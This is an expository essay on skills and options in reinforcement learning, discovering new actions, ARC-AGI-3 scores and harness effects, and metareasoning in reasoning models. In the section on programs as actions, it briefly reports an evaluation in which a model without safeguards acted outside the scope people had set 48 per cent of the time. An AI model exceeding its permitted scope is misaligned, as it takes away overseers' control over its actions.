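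- a starting condition, which marks the states where the agent may begin the skill
- a policy, which picks the primitive actions while the skill is running
- a stopping condition, which gives the probability that the skill ends in each state

For "walk to the door", the starting condition might be that the robot is anywhere in the room, and the policy would control its legs. The stopping probability would be 1 at the door and perhaps 0.01 elsewhere, so that the skill eventually ends even if the robot is stuck behind a sofa. A higher-level policy chooses a skill, the skill runs until it stops, and the higher-level policy chooses again.

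The agent can learn which skill to choose with this update:

Q(s,o) ← Q(s,o) + α[R + γᵏ max Q(s′,o′) − Q(s,o)]

Q(s,o) is the agent's estimate of the return if it starts skill o in state s. The skill ran for k steps and ended in state s′. R is the total reward over those steps, with later rewards discounted. The maximum is over the skills o′ that the agent could start next. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

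Suppose the robot's estimated value for "walk to the door" is 4. The robot tries the skill, bumps into a chair on the first step for a reward of −1, and reaches the door after 20 steps with no other reward. The best skill available at the door has a value of 10. With γ = 0.99, γ²⁰ is about 0.818, so this attempt gives a value of about −1 + 8.18, or 7.18. With α = 0.1, the estimate rises by a tenth of the difference, from 4 to about 4.32.

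A primitive action is a skill that always stops after one step, so k = 1 and the rule becomes Q-learning, a standard method for agents without skills. In its simplest form, Q-learning passes value back one step at a time, so it may need 20 trips to pass the value of reaching the door back to the far side of the room, while the skill's update needs only one.

An agent can also learn a model of each skill that predicts where the skill will end and how much reward the agent will collect along the way. If each skill lasts 20 steps, the agent can look 100 steps ahead with five predictions instead of 100, which leaves fewer chances for errors to build up.

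### Finding skills in the layout of the world

The framework works with any set of skills but doesn't supply one. An early proposal was to look for bottlenecks, states that an agent has to pass through to reach others. In 2001, Amy McGovern and Andrew Barto looked for states that appear in successful attempts but not in failed ones. Later methods map the states, linking each one to those reachable in one step, and measure how often each state lies on the shortest route between two others.

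Suppose a doorway joins two rooms of ten squares each. The 20 squares form 190 pairs, and 100 of these have one square in each room, so the doorway is on the shortest route for 53 per cent of the pairs. The agent rewards itself for reaching the doorway and learns to go there, a skill that is useful for any goal in the other room.

These calculations need an explicit map of the states, which is feasible for two rooms with 21 states but not for every combination of a robot's joint angles. Klissarov and colleagues point out that some of the methods also have to solve the task several times before they can find a bottleneck, so they don't help with tasks the agent can't already solve.

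Eigenoptions, which Marlos Machado and colleagues introduced in 2017, use the map differently. They start from the graph Laplacian, a matrix that records which states are linked. In its simplest form, it has each state's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for each linked pair. Each eigenvector of this matrix assigns a number to every state, and those with the smallest eigenvalues vary slowly across the map. In a corridor of five squares, the slowest one that varies at all has the values −0.60, −0.37, 0, 0.37 and 0.60 from left to right. If e(s) is the number for state s, the skill's reward for a step is

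r = e(s′) − e(s)

An agent trained on this reward walks to the right-hand end and stops, because no further step gains anything. Reversing the signs gives a skill for walking to the left-hand end. Both skills help the agent explore, because an agent that picks single steps at random spends most of its time in the middle.

Neural networks can now estimate these values without a list of states, and the method has worked in 3D navigation and Atari games. But a good estimate needs data from across the environment, which an agent can't collect until it can travel. Current versions therefore extend the explored region gradually. The skills also lead to distant places whether or not anything there matters. In 2025, Tse and colleagues built rewards into the matrix, and the resulting skills behave differently around places with penalties. In 2026, Tse and Machado followed this with a way for a neural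 network to estimate the main eigenvector.

Skill chaining works backwards from a goal. The agent learns a skill that reaches the goal from nearby, and a classifier that predicts where this skill will succeed. The region where it is predicted to succeed becomes the target of the next skill, and so on until the chain reaches the starting point. Similarly, Russell treats standing up as an action because walking and reaching can begin where it ends. But someone has to supply the goal, and the agent has to reach it by luck or see a demonstration before the chain can start.

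### Rewarding behaviours that differ

A method from 2019 called Diversity Is All You Need (DIAYN) does without both a map and a goal. The agent picks a skill number z at random and acts according to that skill, while a second network, the discriminator, tries to guess z from the states the agent visits. The reward in state s is

r = ln q(z|s) − ln p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of picking the skill, and q(z|s) is the probability that the discriminator assigns to that skill after seeing the state. With eight equally likely skills, p is 0.125. If the discriminator assigns the right skill a probability of 0.9, the reward is ln(0.9/0.125), or about 1.97. If it assigns all eight the same probability, the reward is zero. The reward therefore trains the eight skills to visit different states.

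The states these skills reach can differ without being interesting. Klissarov and colleagues report that skills learnt in this way tend to cover only a small area. A robot could earn nearly the full reward by lying on the floor in eight recognisable positions. The skills may also have unpredictable effects, which makes them hard to combine. DADS, a later method, addresses this by rewarding skills whose outcomes a learned model can predict. A robot may well learn to stand up, but neither reward measures whether standing up is more useful than lying on one side.

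### Why skills learnt from reward disappear

The obvious way to get useful skills is to learn them from the task's reward. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) worked out how to do this in *The Option-Critic Architecture*. A person specifies only the number of skills, and the agent learns their policies, their stopping conditions and how to choose between them, all at the same time.

The rule for stopping uses the advantage of carrying on:

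A(s,o) = Q(s,o) − V(s)

V(s) is the average value of the skills the agent might choose in state s, weighted by how likely it is to choose each one. Training makes the current skill more likely to stop in that state if it is worth less than this average, and more likely to continue if it is worth more.

Bacon and colleagues tested the method in four connected rooms, where a third of the agent's moves went wrong. The goal was in a doorway for 1,000 episodes and then moved to a random place in one of the rooms. On average over 350 runs, the agent with skills learnt the original task at a similar rate to two agents without them, and recovered faster after the goal moved. Its skills usually stopped near doorways, though nobody had told it that doorways were useful.

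In practice, the skills often collapse, either shrinking until each lasts a single step or giving way to one skill that runs for the whole task. In both cases, the agent no longer has a set of larger actions to plan with.

The reward doesn't prevent this. As *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) explains, primitive actions are enough to solve any such task optimally, so skills trained only for return tend to disappear. The stopping rule makes this worse. If the agent always chooses the best skill, V is the highest of the skill values, and no skill can have an advantage above zero. Training can then make stopping more likely but never less likely. If the current skill has an estimated value of 4.95 and the best alternative has 5.00, training shortens the current skill, even though the difference may only be noise.

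The usual remedy is a deliberation cost, a margin by which a new skill must beat the current one. With a margin of 0.1, the agent would continue the skill worth 4.95. If the margin is too small, skills still shrink to single steps, and if it is too large, the agent never switches. Someone has to choose the margin for each environment, and Klissarov and colleagues still list a more general solution as an open problem. Even so, *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) builds on the stopping rule for networks made up of specialised parts.

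### What hierarchy contributed in 2019

Hierarchical agents sometimes succeeded where ordinary ones failed, and researchers usually gave several reasons at once. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tried to separate these reasons. In their four tasks, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk round a U-shaped corridor or push blocks. The best hierarchical method, HIRO, did well on tasks where ordinary agents made almost no progress. Every ten steps, HIRO's higher-level network sets a target position, and its lower-level network moves the joints to reach it.

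One possible reason was that large actions are easier to learn from. To test this, the researchers trained an ordinary agent on experience that was 70 per cent its own and 30 per cent collected by HIRO. This agent was competitive with HIRO once its updates used the rewards from three steps instead of one, though it did slightly worse on the corridor task. Good data therefore mattered more than having large actions to learn about.

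The other possibility was better exploration. Nachum and colleagues trained five ordinary agents and let a randomly chosen one control the robot for several steps before choosing again. In another scheme, one agent pursued the reward while a second practised reaching random positions, and control switched between them. Each scheme roughly matched HIRO on three of the four tasks, though neither had a higher-level policy.

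Sticking with a choice helps because random steps tend to cancel out. An agent that steps left or right at random 100 times typically ends up about 10 steps from where it started. If it keeps each random direction for 10 steps before choosing again, it typically ends up about 32 steps away.

The study concluded that most of the benefit came from exploration. But it tested each task separately, so skills learned in one task could not be reused in another, and Nachum and colleagues acknowledged that hierarchy might help more with transfer. They had also specified that the robots' goals would be positions on the floor, so the robots explored in units that people had already chosen as meaningful. Russell thought the missing step was discovering such units.

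### Skills inside a trained network

Language models offer another source of skills, because they are trained on descriptions of most things people do. Klissarov and colleagues divide this work into four groups, in which a model measures how well a situation matches a description, gives feedback on behaviour, writes a reward for a skill as computer code, or acts as the policy itself. Voyager's saved Minecraft programs work much like options, since each contains a procedure that the agent can call as a unit. A language model can give some indication of which behaviours are worth packaging, which DIAYN cannot. But it draws on what Russell calls the "library" of actions in human language and culture, and he also wanted machines to find actions that have no name yet.

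In the most informative recent experiment, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) looked for skills inside networks that had learnt only to predict the next action (*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*). They used a grid world and a simulated four-legged robot. In both, an agent had to visit coloured places in a given order. The networks learnt from records of capable agents doing this. The records contained observations and actions, but no rewards and no labels showing which colour the agent was heading for.

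The networks worked out the destinations anyway. In the grid world, a simple linear classifier could read the current one from the network's internal activity, with more confidence as the agent moved and gave away more about where it was going. The researchers then checked whether they could control behaviour through that activity. If e is the list of numbers passing through a middle layer, they changed it to

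e + Ue

where U is a matrix trained for one destination. While a given matrix was active, the agent headed for the corresponding place. By switching the matrices in the right order, the researchers got the network to complete longer routes, in orders that had not appeared in its training, with a high success rate.

That test still relied on people to label the destinations and choose the moments to switch. The next step removed both. Kobayashi and colleagues froze the original network and trained a second one, the metacontroller, to improve its predictions by adjusting its activity. During this training, the metacontroller could see the whole record, including what happened later. A gate decided when to change the code z that determines the adjustment:

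zₜ = βₜz̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ)zₜ₋₁

The old code stays in use when the gate β is near 0, and the newly proposed code z̃ replaces it when β is near 1. A penalty on information in the proposed codes encouraged simple, reusable ones. Although nothing in the training directly rewarded infrequent switching, the gate learnt to stay shut for long stretches and open when the agent changed destination, so the method discovered both the skills and when each should stop.

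Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to choose among these codes, rewarding the agent only if it completed the whole route. This worked on the new, longer tasks, where ordinary GRPO on the same pretrained network failed. When the network chose one primitive action at a time, it succeeded about once in a million attempts. GRPO can learn only from groups that contain both successes and failures, and with eight attempts per group, only about one group in 125,000 would.

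Two controls help to explain the success. In one, the metacontroller changed its code at every step. This version also succeeded fairly often at the start, but it failed to learn from its successes. Exploration was the whole benefit in most of the 2019 results, but here the agent also needed long-lasting choices to work out which decisions had earned the reward. In the other control, the researchers trained the main network and the metacontroller together. For most settings, the gate then opened only once, at the start, which is another form of the whole-task collapse. The main network therefore had to learn to predict behaviour first and then be frozen.

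Kobayashi and colleagues urge caution about their own results because they built the tasks out of subgoals. An equally important limit is that the agents in the records already knew how to walk from colour to colour, so the network recovered their skills and combined them in new ways. Russell's robot starts with only its motors and has no other agents to learn from.

### Does a large network need an explicit hierarchy?

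One view is that large networks form these abstractions by themselves, so designers don't need to add options. This is mathematically possible, since an ordinary policy can be optimal without any skills. Kobayashi and colleagues provide evidence that abstractions do form, and they cite related findings, including signs of planning in a language model writing rhymed poems and planning routines in networks trained by reinforcement learning to play the puzzle game Sokoban. Agents that choose one token at a time can also work on software for hours. Klissarov and colleagues partly support this view, arguing that the learning algorithm makes a system hierarchical and that a single network can hold the skills in its weights.

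But an agent can represent a skill without being able to explore with it. Although the network in the GRPO experiment contained usable representations of the destinations, when it tried a new task it mostly repeated action sequences from its training instead of visiting destinations in a new order. Small random changes to individual steps did not produce a different plan.

A language model can get around this problem by writing down its plan, which the small networks could not do. If it happens to write "check the database first" instead of "check the network first", those few random tokens change what it does for the next hour. The sentence stays in its context and guides its later actions, largely as a higher-level policy would. GRPO's failure in the grid world is therefore weak evidence about models that reason in text. Writing down a plan should help less with skills that are hard to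 put into words, such as balancing on four legs or judging the tone of a letter.

A fair comparison would train copies of one pretrained model with ordinary reinforcement learning and with reinforcement learning over discovered skills. Both versions would get the same total computation, including any used to discover the skills. The tasks would need two, four and then eight subgoals, in orders missing from the training data. If an ordinary agent completes each stage one time in ten, it completes two stages once in 100 attempts but eight only once in 100 million. If large networks need no explicit hierarchy, the performance gap between the two versions should close as models grow, even on the longest tasks. If the gap still widens with the number of subgoals at every model size, the case for explicit skills becomes much stronger.

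Looking inside the network would help researchers interpret the result. They could change a suspected skill halfway through a task and see whether the agent follows the new course to its end, as Kobayashi and colleagues did with destinations. If it does, that would show that the network has a reusable unit, but not that it can form new ones.

A test for new skills would give the agent a robot body or software whose useful routines appear nowhere in its training data. The agent would learn one task by trial, then face another with a different goal that requires the same routine. If an ordinary network needs far fewer attempts at the second task than a copy that skipped the first, and changing the same internal signal starts the routine in both tasks, it has packaged the routine as a single action without an explicit hierarchy. If it has to relearn the routine while an agent with options does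 not, it has not packaged the routine this way.

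## Finding actions that nobody listed

A skill combines actions that an agent can already take. Some agents, like the driver with the unlabelled buttons, don't know what their actions do and have to find out by trying them. In other cases, nobody has listed the useful action. For example, a driver might use the car's jack to lift a fallen branch off the road, a use the handbook doesn't mention.

### Programs as actions

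Suppose a billing agent has three tools, which fetch a statement, edit a report and send an email. The agent suspects that customers have paid some invoices twice. There are about 50 million pairs among 10,000 payments, and none of the tools compares them. If the agent can also write and run Python, it can find the duplicates in seconds with a ten-line program, an action its designers never listed.

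An agent that can write code can make a computer do almost anything the agent's permissions allow. It still has to think of the right program and know that it works. A program that finds double payments is easy to think of, because programmers have written about duplicate records for decades. The agent still has to test it, because the program might mistake two equal instalments for a double payment. Both steps are much harder with undocumented software, because the agent can only learn what a request does by trying it.

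Such an agent has discovered an action when it begins to use a program it would almost never have written before, can predict the result, and includes it in later plans. One objection is that this isn't discovery, because every program is a string of text and a language model can already produce any string. By the same reasoning, Russell's robot would discover nothing by learning to stand, because standing up is a sequence of motor currents it could already produce. Being able to write any program also doesn't help an agent choose the one it needs.

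A weaker form of the objection is harder to dismiss, because the agent that looks for double payments has probably recalled a standard technique. The action is missing from the designers' list but isn't new to the model. The same doubt applies to agents that exceed their instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in one 2026 evaluation GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, acted outside the scope that people had set for it 48 per cent of the time, while the later GPT-6 Astra never did. Agents evidently find options that their designers meant to exclude, but people may have described those options many times. Better evidence of discovery has to come from situations that the training text doesn't cover.

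### Boxes and ramps

An experiment at OpenAI avoided the problem by using agents that had not been trained on any text. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) used standard reinforcement learning on a large scale to train two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. Each time one team found a better strategy, the other had to adapt, so the competition kept producing new problems that nobody had to write.

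The researchers found clear evidence of six phases of strategy. In one, the hiders built shelters from several boxes. The seekers then discovered that they could use a ramp to get over an obstacle. The designers had supplied the objects and the means of moving them, but the agents found uses that the designers had not foreseen.

Here reinforcement learning found the new actions, and competition seems to have directed the search. Baker and colleagues compared competition with intrinsic motivation, which rewards an agent for, for example, reaching unfamiliar states. They found that competition led to behaviour much closer to skills that people care about. That makes sense, because an unusual pile of boxes may earn a novelty reward, but in hide-and-seek it helps only if it keeps the seekers out.

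The method needs a world where agents can fail an enormous number of times, and an opponent or some other pressure that rewards useful discoveries. The billing agent has neither, but it has a great deal of knowledge from text. The next experiment relied on that kind of knowledge instead.

### Skills saved as programs

*Voyager* (2023) describes the agent mentioned earlier that plays Minecraft by writing code. The system proposes a task that suits the agent's surroundings and possessions. A language model then writes a program for the task, runs it and revises it after any errors. When a separate check confirms success, the system saves the program in a library, where later programs can call it. A program for making a wooden tool, for instance, could start by calling one that collects wood. When the researchers moved Voyager to a new Minecraft world, it used its library to solve new tasks,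 while other methods did poorly.

Most of this came from text and software. Players have written a great deal about Minecraft, and the language model could draw on that when it chose tasks and wrote code. *VoyagerVision* (2025) explains that the programs also called Mineflayer, a ready-made library for controlling a Minecraft character. So Voyager didn't have to learn to control its body. DreamerV3 did learn to act in Minecraft by trial and error, but it didn't produce a library of programs that it could call by name.

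*VoyagerVision*, a successor that adds visual information, also has an example of an action that can be described but not carried out. A language model can easily suggest making a copper sword, since the phrase makes sense, but the agent can't make one because the game has no such item. The results of running the program therefore matter as much as the model's ideas.

Minecraft is a poor test of whether the model can play without a guide, because the model has read about the game. By 2026, agents were using the same approach, writing programs and keeping the ones that worked, in games they could not have read about.

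### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to test how efficiently machines learn, released a collection of such games in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes them. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. A game may accept five keys, an undo command and the selection of any cell, so there are at most 4,102 inputs at each turn. The player knows which inputs are available, but not what they do, what the coloured shapes represent or how to win.

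A player might press a key, see a shape turn, and guess that the shape has to line up with another one. If nothing happens when the two line up, the guess was wrong. The easy first level introduces the basic controls, and later levels combine several rules. The designers left out words, numbers and recognisable pictures, and tried not to imitate existing games. They also required that random play win a level at most once in 10,000 attempts.

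The score for a level depends on how many inputs the player uses:

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

Here h is the number of inputs in the human baseline and a is the number the agent used. If people need 10 inputs and the agent needs 100, the agent scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the weights run from 1 to 6 and add up to 21. An agent that matches the human baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or about 29 per cent. If it needs twice as many inputs on those levels, it scores 7 per cent. The formula does not penalise thinking, however long it takes.

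People can solve every game, in that at least two of the ten people who tried each one completed it. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored only 48 per cent on the 25 public games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that people received the same prompt and the same information about the available inputs as machines did, and had only one attempt at each game, so the comparison is fair in this important respect.

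Reinforcement learning by itself did fairly well on the 2025 preview. The best system, StochasticGoose, was a convolutional network (a type often used for images) that learned by reinforcement and scored 12.58 per cent, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). But the preview allowed up to 96,000 steps in a single game, as *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports. The official test of 2026 stops an agent at five times the human baseline, so on a level that takes people 50 inputs, the agent has 250. That is very little for a network that has to learn everything from reward. The agent needs a way to explore before it starts, and meta-reinforcement learning tries to teach it one.

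### The scores of 2026

The frontier language models began near zero. The official results on the 55 semi-private games, which developers can't inspect, were:

| Month | Model | Harness | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.78 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9 |

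By November, ARC Prize's results table showed 100.00 per cent for GPT-6.2, 99.09 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. These scores are comparable with the 99.9 per cent rather than the 62.7, because the same table lists the original GPT-6 at 99.95. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* similarly warns against comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, because the harnesses were different.

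Some of the models' early difficulty may have come from seeing the games rather than discovering their rules. When *DiG-bench* (2026) reproduced the logic of five public games in short strings of text, people no longer needed fewer steps than the models, though the copies were not exact because some of the puzzles depend on space. However, a harness that researchers had built around three of the public games raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of another game, so the model could read the grid well enough there. On yet another game, the model scored zero with or without the harness.

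### What the harness preserved

The two harnesses in Astra's results differ mainly in what the model keeps from earlier turns. With the Standard harness, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning and summarises long histories through compaction, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains.

OpenAI had already found that this mattered for GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. The model had to work out the game again each turn from a list of moves and some brief comments. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens.

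Astra's weights are the same in both harnesses, and neither harness contains hints about the games. The 37-point gap therefore suggests that the model has the ability to work out unfamiliar controls but can't fully use it when it keeps losing its earlier thinking. A person who forgot everything except a page of notes after each move would also struggle with these games. Keeping its earlier thinking lets the model build one idea on another, which is a small version of cumulative learning within a single game.

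The results at different levels of reasoning effort make the role of private reasoning less clear. With effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2 per cent on the Standard harness and 96.7 per cent on the Provider Adapter. At maximum effort, it scored 62.7 and 98.6 per cent. The gain from the Provider Adapter was larger at "none", where the model had less private reasoning to preserve, so compaction may account for much of the gain. On the Standard harness, Astra also scored higher at "none" than at "low", where it scored 17.5 per cent, possibly because a model that can't reason privately reasons in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

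Besides providing memory, a harness can plan, run a series of actions or let the model execute a strategy as code, as *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes. In a reply to OpenAI quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejected harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that every customer can use. This distinction is sensible because, when a harness includes a person's strategy for the games, the score partly reflects that person's ability.

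### Discovery or practice

Using the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average, so it did not solve the games by trying everything. It kept notes in its own shorthand on what it had found out, such as which cell rotates a mechanism and which one makes it longer.

In a separate trial, ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened. Textbooks describe how to search a maze, but not the rules these guards followed, so Astra had to learn those by playing. Once the patrol program worked, Astra could choose to run it as a single action. Voyager's programs also gave it new actions, but its game already had plenty of guides.

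Smaller models can use this approach too. ARC Prize gave its first milestone prize for open-source entries to The Duck, a system from Tufa Labs in which a small language model plays by writing and running Python. The Duck relies more on its harness, since people decided that the model should treat each game as a programming problem.

It is harder to say what kind of training gave the frontier models this ability. Skill at inferring rules from fixed examples was not enough. In ARC Prize's table, Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7 on ARC-AGI-2, both of which show the examples in advance, but only 2.55 on ARC-AGI-3. Reinforcement learning on tasks that require exploring and recovering from mistakes could explain why the frontier models do better, but so could their size.

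Practice on similar games may also explain Opus 5's gain on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the benchmark's format became public and has not explained the gain. ARC Prize attributed it to stronger reasoning. Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his private collection of puzzle games, and found a much smaller improvement over Opus 4.8. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way.

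A player who knows the rules before touching the controls has recalled them or made a lucky guess. Ning's result therefore suggests that part of Opus 5's gain came from practice with this type of game, although it can't show what Anthropic used for training. It also concerns a different model from Astra. Memorisation would not be enough to explain Astra's score on the semi-private games, because developers can't see them and their mechanics overlap little with those of the public games. But practice on thousands of invented games might have covered many of the same ideas.

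Even a perfect score would be little evidence that a model can find actions outside the designers' list, because the designers chose every input the player can use. ARC Prize also acknowledges that the games have fixed rules and closed goals. The 2026 games are good evidence that models can learn unfamiliar controls. Hide-and-seek is still the clearer example of finding unforeseen uses for familiar things, and language played no part in it.

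### When each trial takes ten seconds

A robot has to make such discoveries with far fewer trials. The ARC-AGI-3 software runs at 1,000 frames per second or more, so a program can take a million random steps in about 17 minutes. A robot arm that needs ten seconds for each attempt would take 116 days to make a million, even if it ran without stopping or breaking. Simulation saves most of that time, as it did in hide-and-seek. But an action that relies on an error in the simulated physics won't work on a real arm, so the robot still has to test its discoveries in the real world.

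Knowledge from text can reduce the number of trials by suggesting what is worth attempting. A language model may well suggest twisting a stuck part and pulling it gently. That description doesn't specify the force or the angle, so the robot has to learn those from demonstrations or practice. A robot has to convert the description into motor commands, whereas for a program the description of an action is often nearly the same as the action itself.

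Robots have become useful at tasks that people choose for them. In late 2026, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a success rate of 96 per cent, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. That is impressive outside a laboratory, but people assigned the sorting task, so the result is evidence of reliable skill rather than discovery. Reliability also matters more as plans get longer. If each action had an independent 96 per cent chance of success, the robot would complete a plan of 20 actions only 44 per cent of the time.

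A physical version of the hide-and-seek test would give a robot an unfamiliar gripper, some loose objects and a goal just out of reach. If the robot worked out within an hour that it could use a box as a step, and did the same with a crate the next day, it would have found an action that nobody had listed.

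## Managing mental activity: what to think about and when to stop

The ARC-AGI-3 score counts a player's moves but not the time spent thinking between them. Elsewhere, thinking takes time and money, and an agent that spends an hour on one part of a problem has an hour less for the rest. Russell had worked on the management of mental activity, also called metareasoning, long before he put it on his list. In *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), he and Eric Wefald proposed that an agent should choose its computations as it chooses its actions, by comparing the likely benefit of each with the time and other resources it requires.

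### The value of a computation

A computation is any step of thinking, such as looking one move further ahead in chess or rereading a clause in a contract. It changes nothing in the world except the agent's beliefs, so it is worth doing only if it might lead to a better choice. Its value is

V(c) = E[maxₐ U(a | b′)] − maxₐ U(a | b) − cost(c)

U(a | b) is the gain the agent expects from action a, given its present beliefs b. After computation c, its beliefs will be b′, and E is the average over the possible results of c.

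Suppose action A is worth 0.6, and action B is worth either 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance. B is worth 0.5 on average, so an agent that has to act now should choose A. If it first works out which value B has, it will choose B half the time and get 0.9, and choose A the other half and get 0.6, for an average of 0.75. The computation therefore adds 0.15 on average, and the agent should do it if the time and energy it takes are worth less than that. If A were worth 0.95, the same computation would be worth nothing, even though the agent would be just as uncertain about B, because it would choose A either way.

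An ideal agent would keep thinking as long as some computation had a positive value, and then take the action that looked best. No real agent can follow this rule exactly, because the value of one computation often depends on the ones that come after it. Suppose the agent can't find out B's value for certain but can run a check that is right 60 per cent of the time. One favourable result raises B's expected value from 0.5 to 0.58, which is still below A, so a single check is useless. Two favourable results in a row raise it to about 0.65, which is above A. Given the chance of getting both, the pair of checks is worth about 0.014, but the agent can find this value only by considering the checks together.

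*Learning to select computations* (2017) models the full problem of choosing what to think about and when to stop as its own decision process, in which the states are the agent's beliefs and the actions are computations. With ten possible computations and two possible results for each, there are 20 ways to continue at each step and 64 million possible sequences after six steps. Evaluating them all would usually take far more thought than the original decision.

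A common shortcut is to value each computation as if the agent had to act immediately afterwards. This would make the agent with the 60 per cent check give up too soon, but *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) points to experiments in which short-sighted metareasoning still beat planning without metareasoning. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) describes another shortcut, splitting the problem into smaller ones that each compare one action with its best alternative.

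AlphaGo used a simpler approximation. At each point in its search it extended the move m with the highest score:

score(m) = Q(m) + k P(m) √N / (1 + n(m))

Q(m) is the average result of the continuations examined so far, P(m) is the probability that the policy network gave the move, n(m) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries, and k is a constant. With k = 1 and N = 100, a move with Q = 0.55, P = 0.5 and 60 tries scores about 0.63. A slightly worse-looking move with Q = 0.50, P = 0.3 and only 9 tries scores 0.80, so AlphaGo examines it next.

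The second term roughly approximates the value of finding out more, since it is large for plausible moves that have had little attention. But it doesn't depend on whether learning more could change the final choice. The formula also has no rule for stopping, so the search ended at a time limit or after a fixed number of simulations.

### How reward lengthened the reasoning of language models

A language model does much of its thinking by writing. Each token it writes before its answer is a computation that later tokens can use. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer therefore trains the model to choose which computations to do and when to stop. This roughly solves the problem Russell and Wefald posed, for the case where thinking longer carries no penalty.

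The best-known public demonstration is *DeepSeek-R1*, published by DeepSeek in January 2025. DeepSeek trained a base model with GRPO on questions with checkable answers, without first showing it examples of long reasoning, and rewarded it for correct answers in the right format. During training, the accuracy of this model, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent on AIME 2024, a hard American maths competition. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each question raised it to 86.7 per cent.

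R1-Zero's reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. It began to check earlier steps, go back when something looked wrong and try a different method, although nobody had programmed it to do any of this. In one example that the researchers called an "aha moment", the model interrupted its algebra to start again. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so training for the released model, DeepSeek-R1, started with a small set of readable examples.

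Accuracy and length rose together, but this does not prove that the extra length improved accuracy. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traced part of the growth in length to GRPO, which in its original form divides an answer's effect on training by the number of tokens in the answer. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.38, each token gets −0.00038 when the answer is 1,000 tokens long, but only about −0.0001 when it is 4,000 tokens long. Long wrong answers are therefore penalized less per token, and the model drifts towards writing them. When Liu and colleagues removed the division, the model kept its accuracy with fewer tokens.

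They also found that DeepSeek's base model already wrote passages of self-correction before any reinforcement learning. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) showed why this matters in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, which gave two small models, Qwen and Llama, the same reinforcement learning on a game of combining numbers to reach a target. Qwen, which already checked its work and backtracked fairly often before training, improved much more than Llama, which rarely did either.

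The researchers then trained Llama briefly on examples of these habits. Afterwards it improved about as much as Qwen, even when the examples ended in wrong answers, as long as they contained checking and backtracking. So reward led the model to use these habits more often and on problems where they helped, but it had to be using them occasionally already. The result bears on a wider dispute about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities at all.

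### Overthinking, giving up and wandering

If training doesn't penalize extra thinking, it does little to teach a model when to stop. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, published by Chen, Xu and colleagues at the end of 2024, gave an early example. When asked for the sum of 2 and 3, the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview worked out the answer 13 times. Models of its kind used about 20 times as many tokens as ordinary models to reach the same result. By the formula above, every solution after the first had negative value, because it used more computation and could not improve the answer.

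On hard problems the same models often abandoned the right idea too early. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 70 per cent of the wrong answers it examined contained at least one correct line of thought, which the model had dropped. Wrong answers were much longer than right ones, because the model kept switching to something new. The model became more accurate, without further training, when a small penalty was applied as it wrote to words that introduce a change of approach. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) reports that models returned to options they had already examined and drew conclusions that their search did not support.

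*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time. As the number of discs increased, the models at first used more tokens for reasoning. Near the point where they began to fail completely, they used fewer, although they had plenty left.

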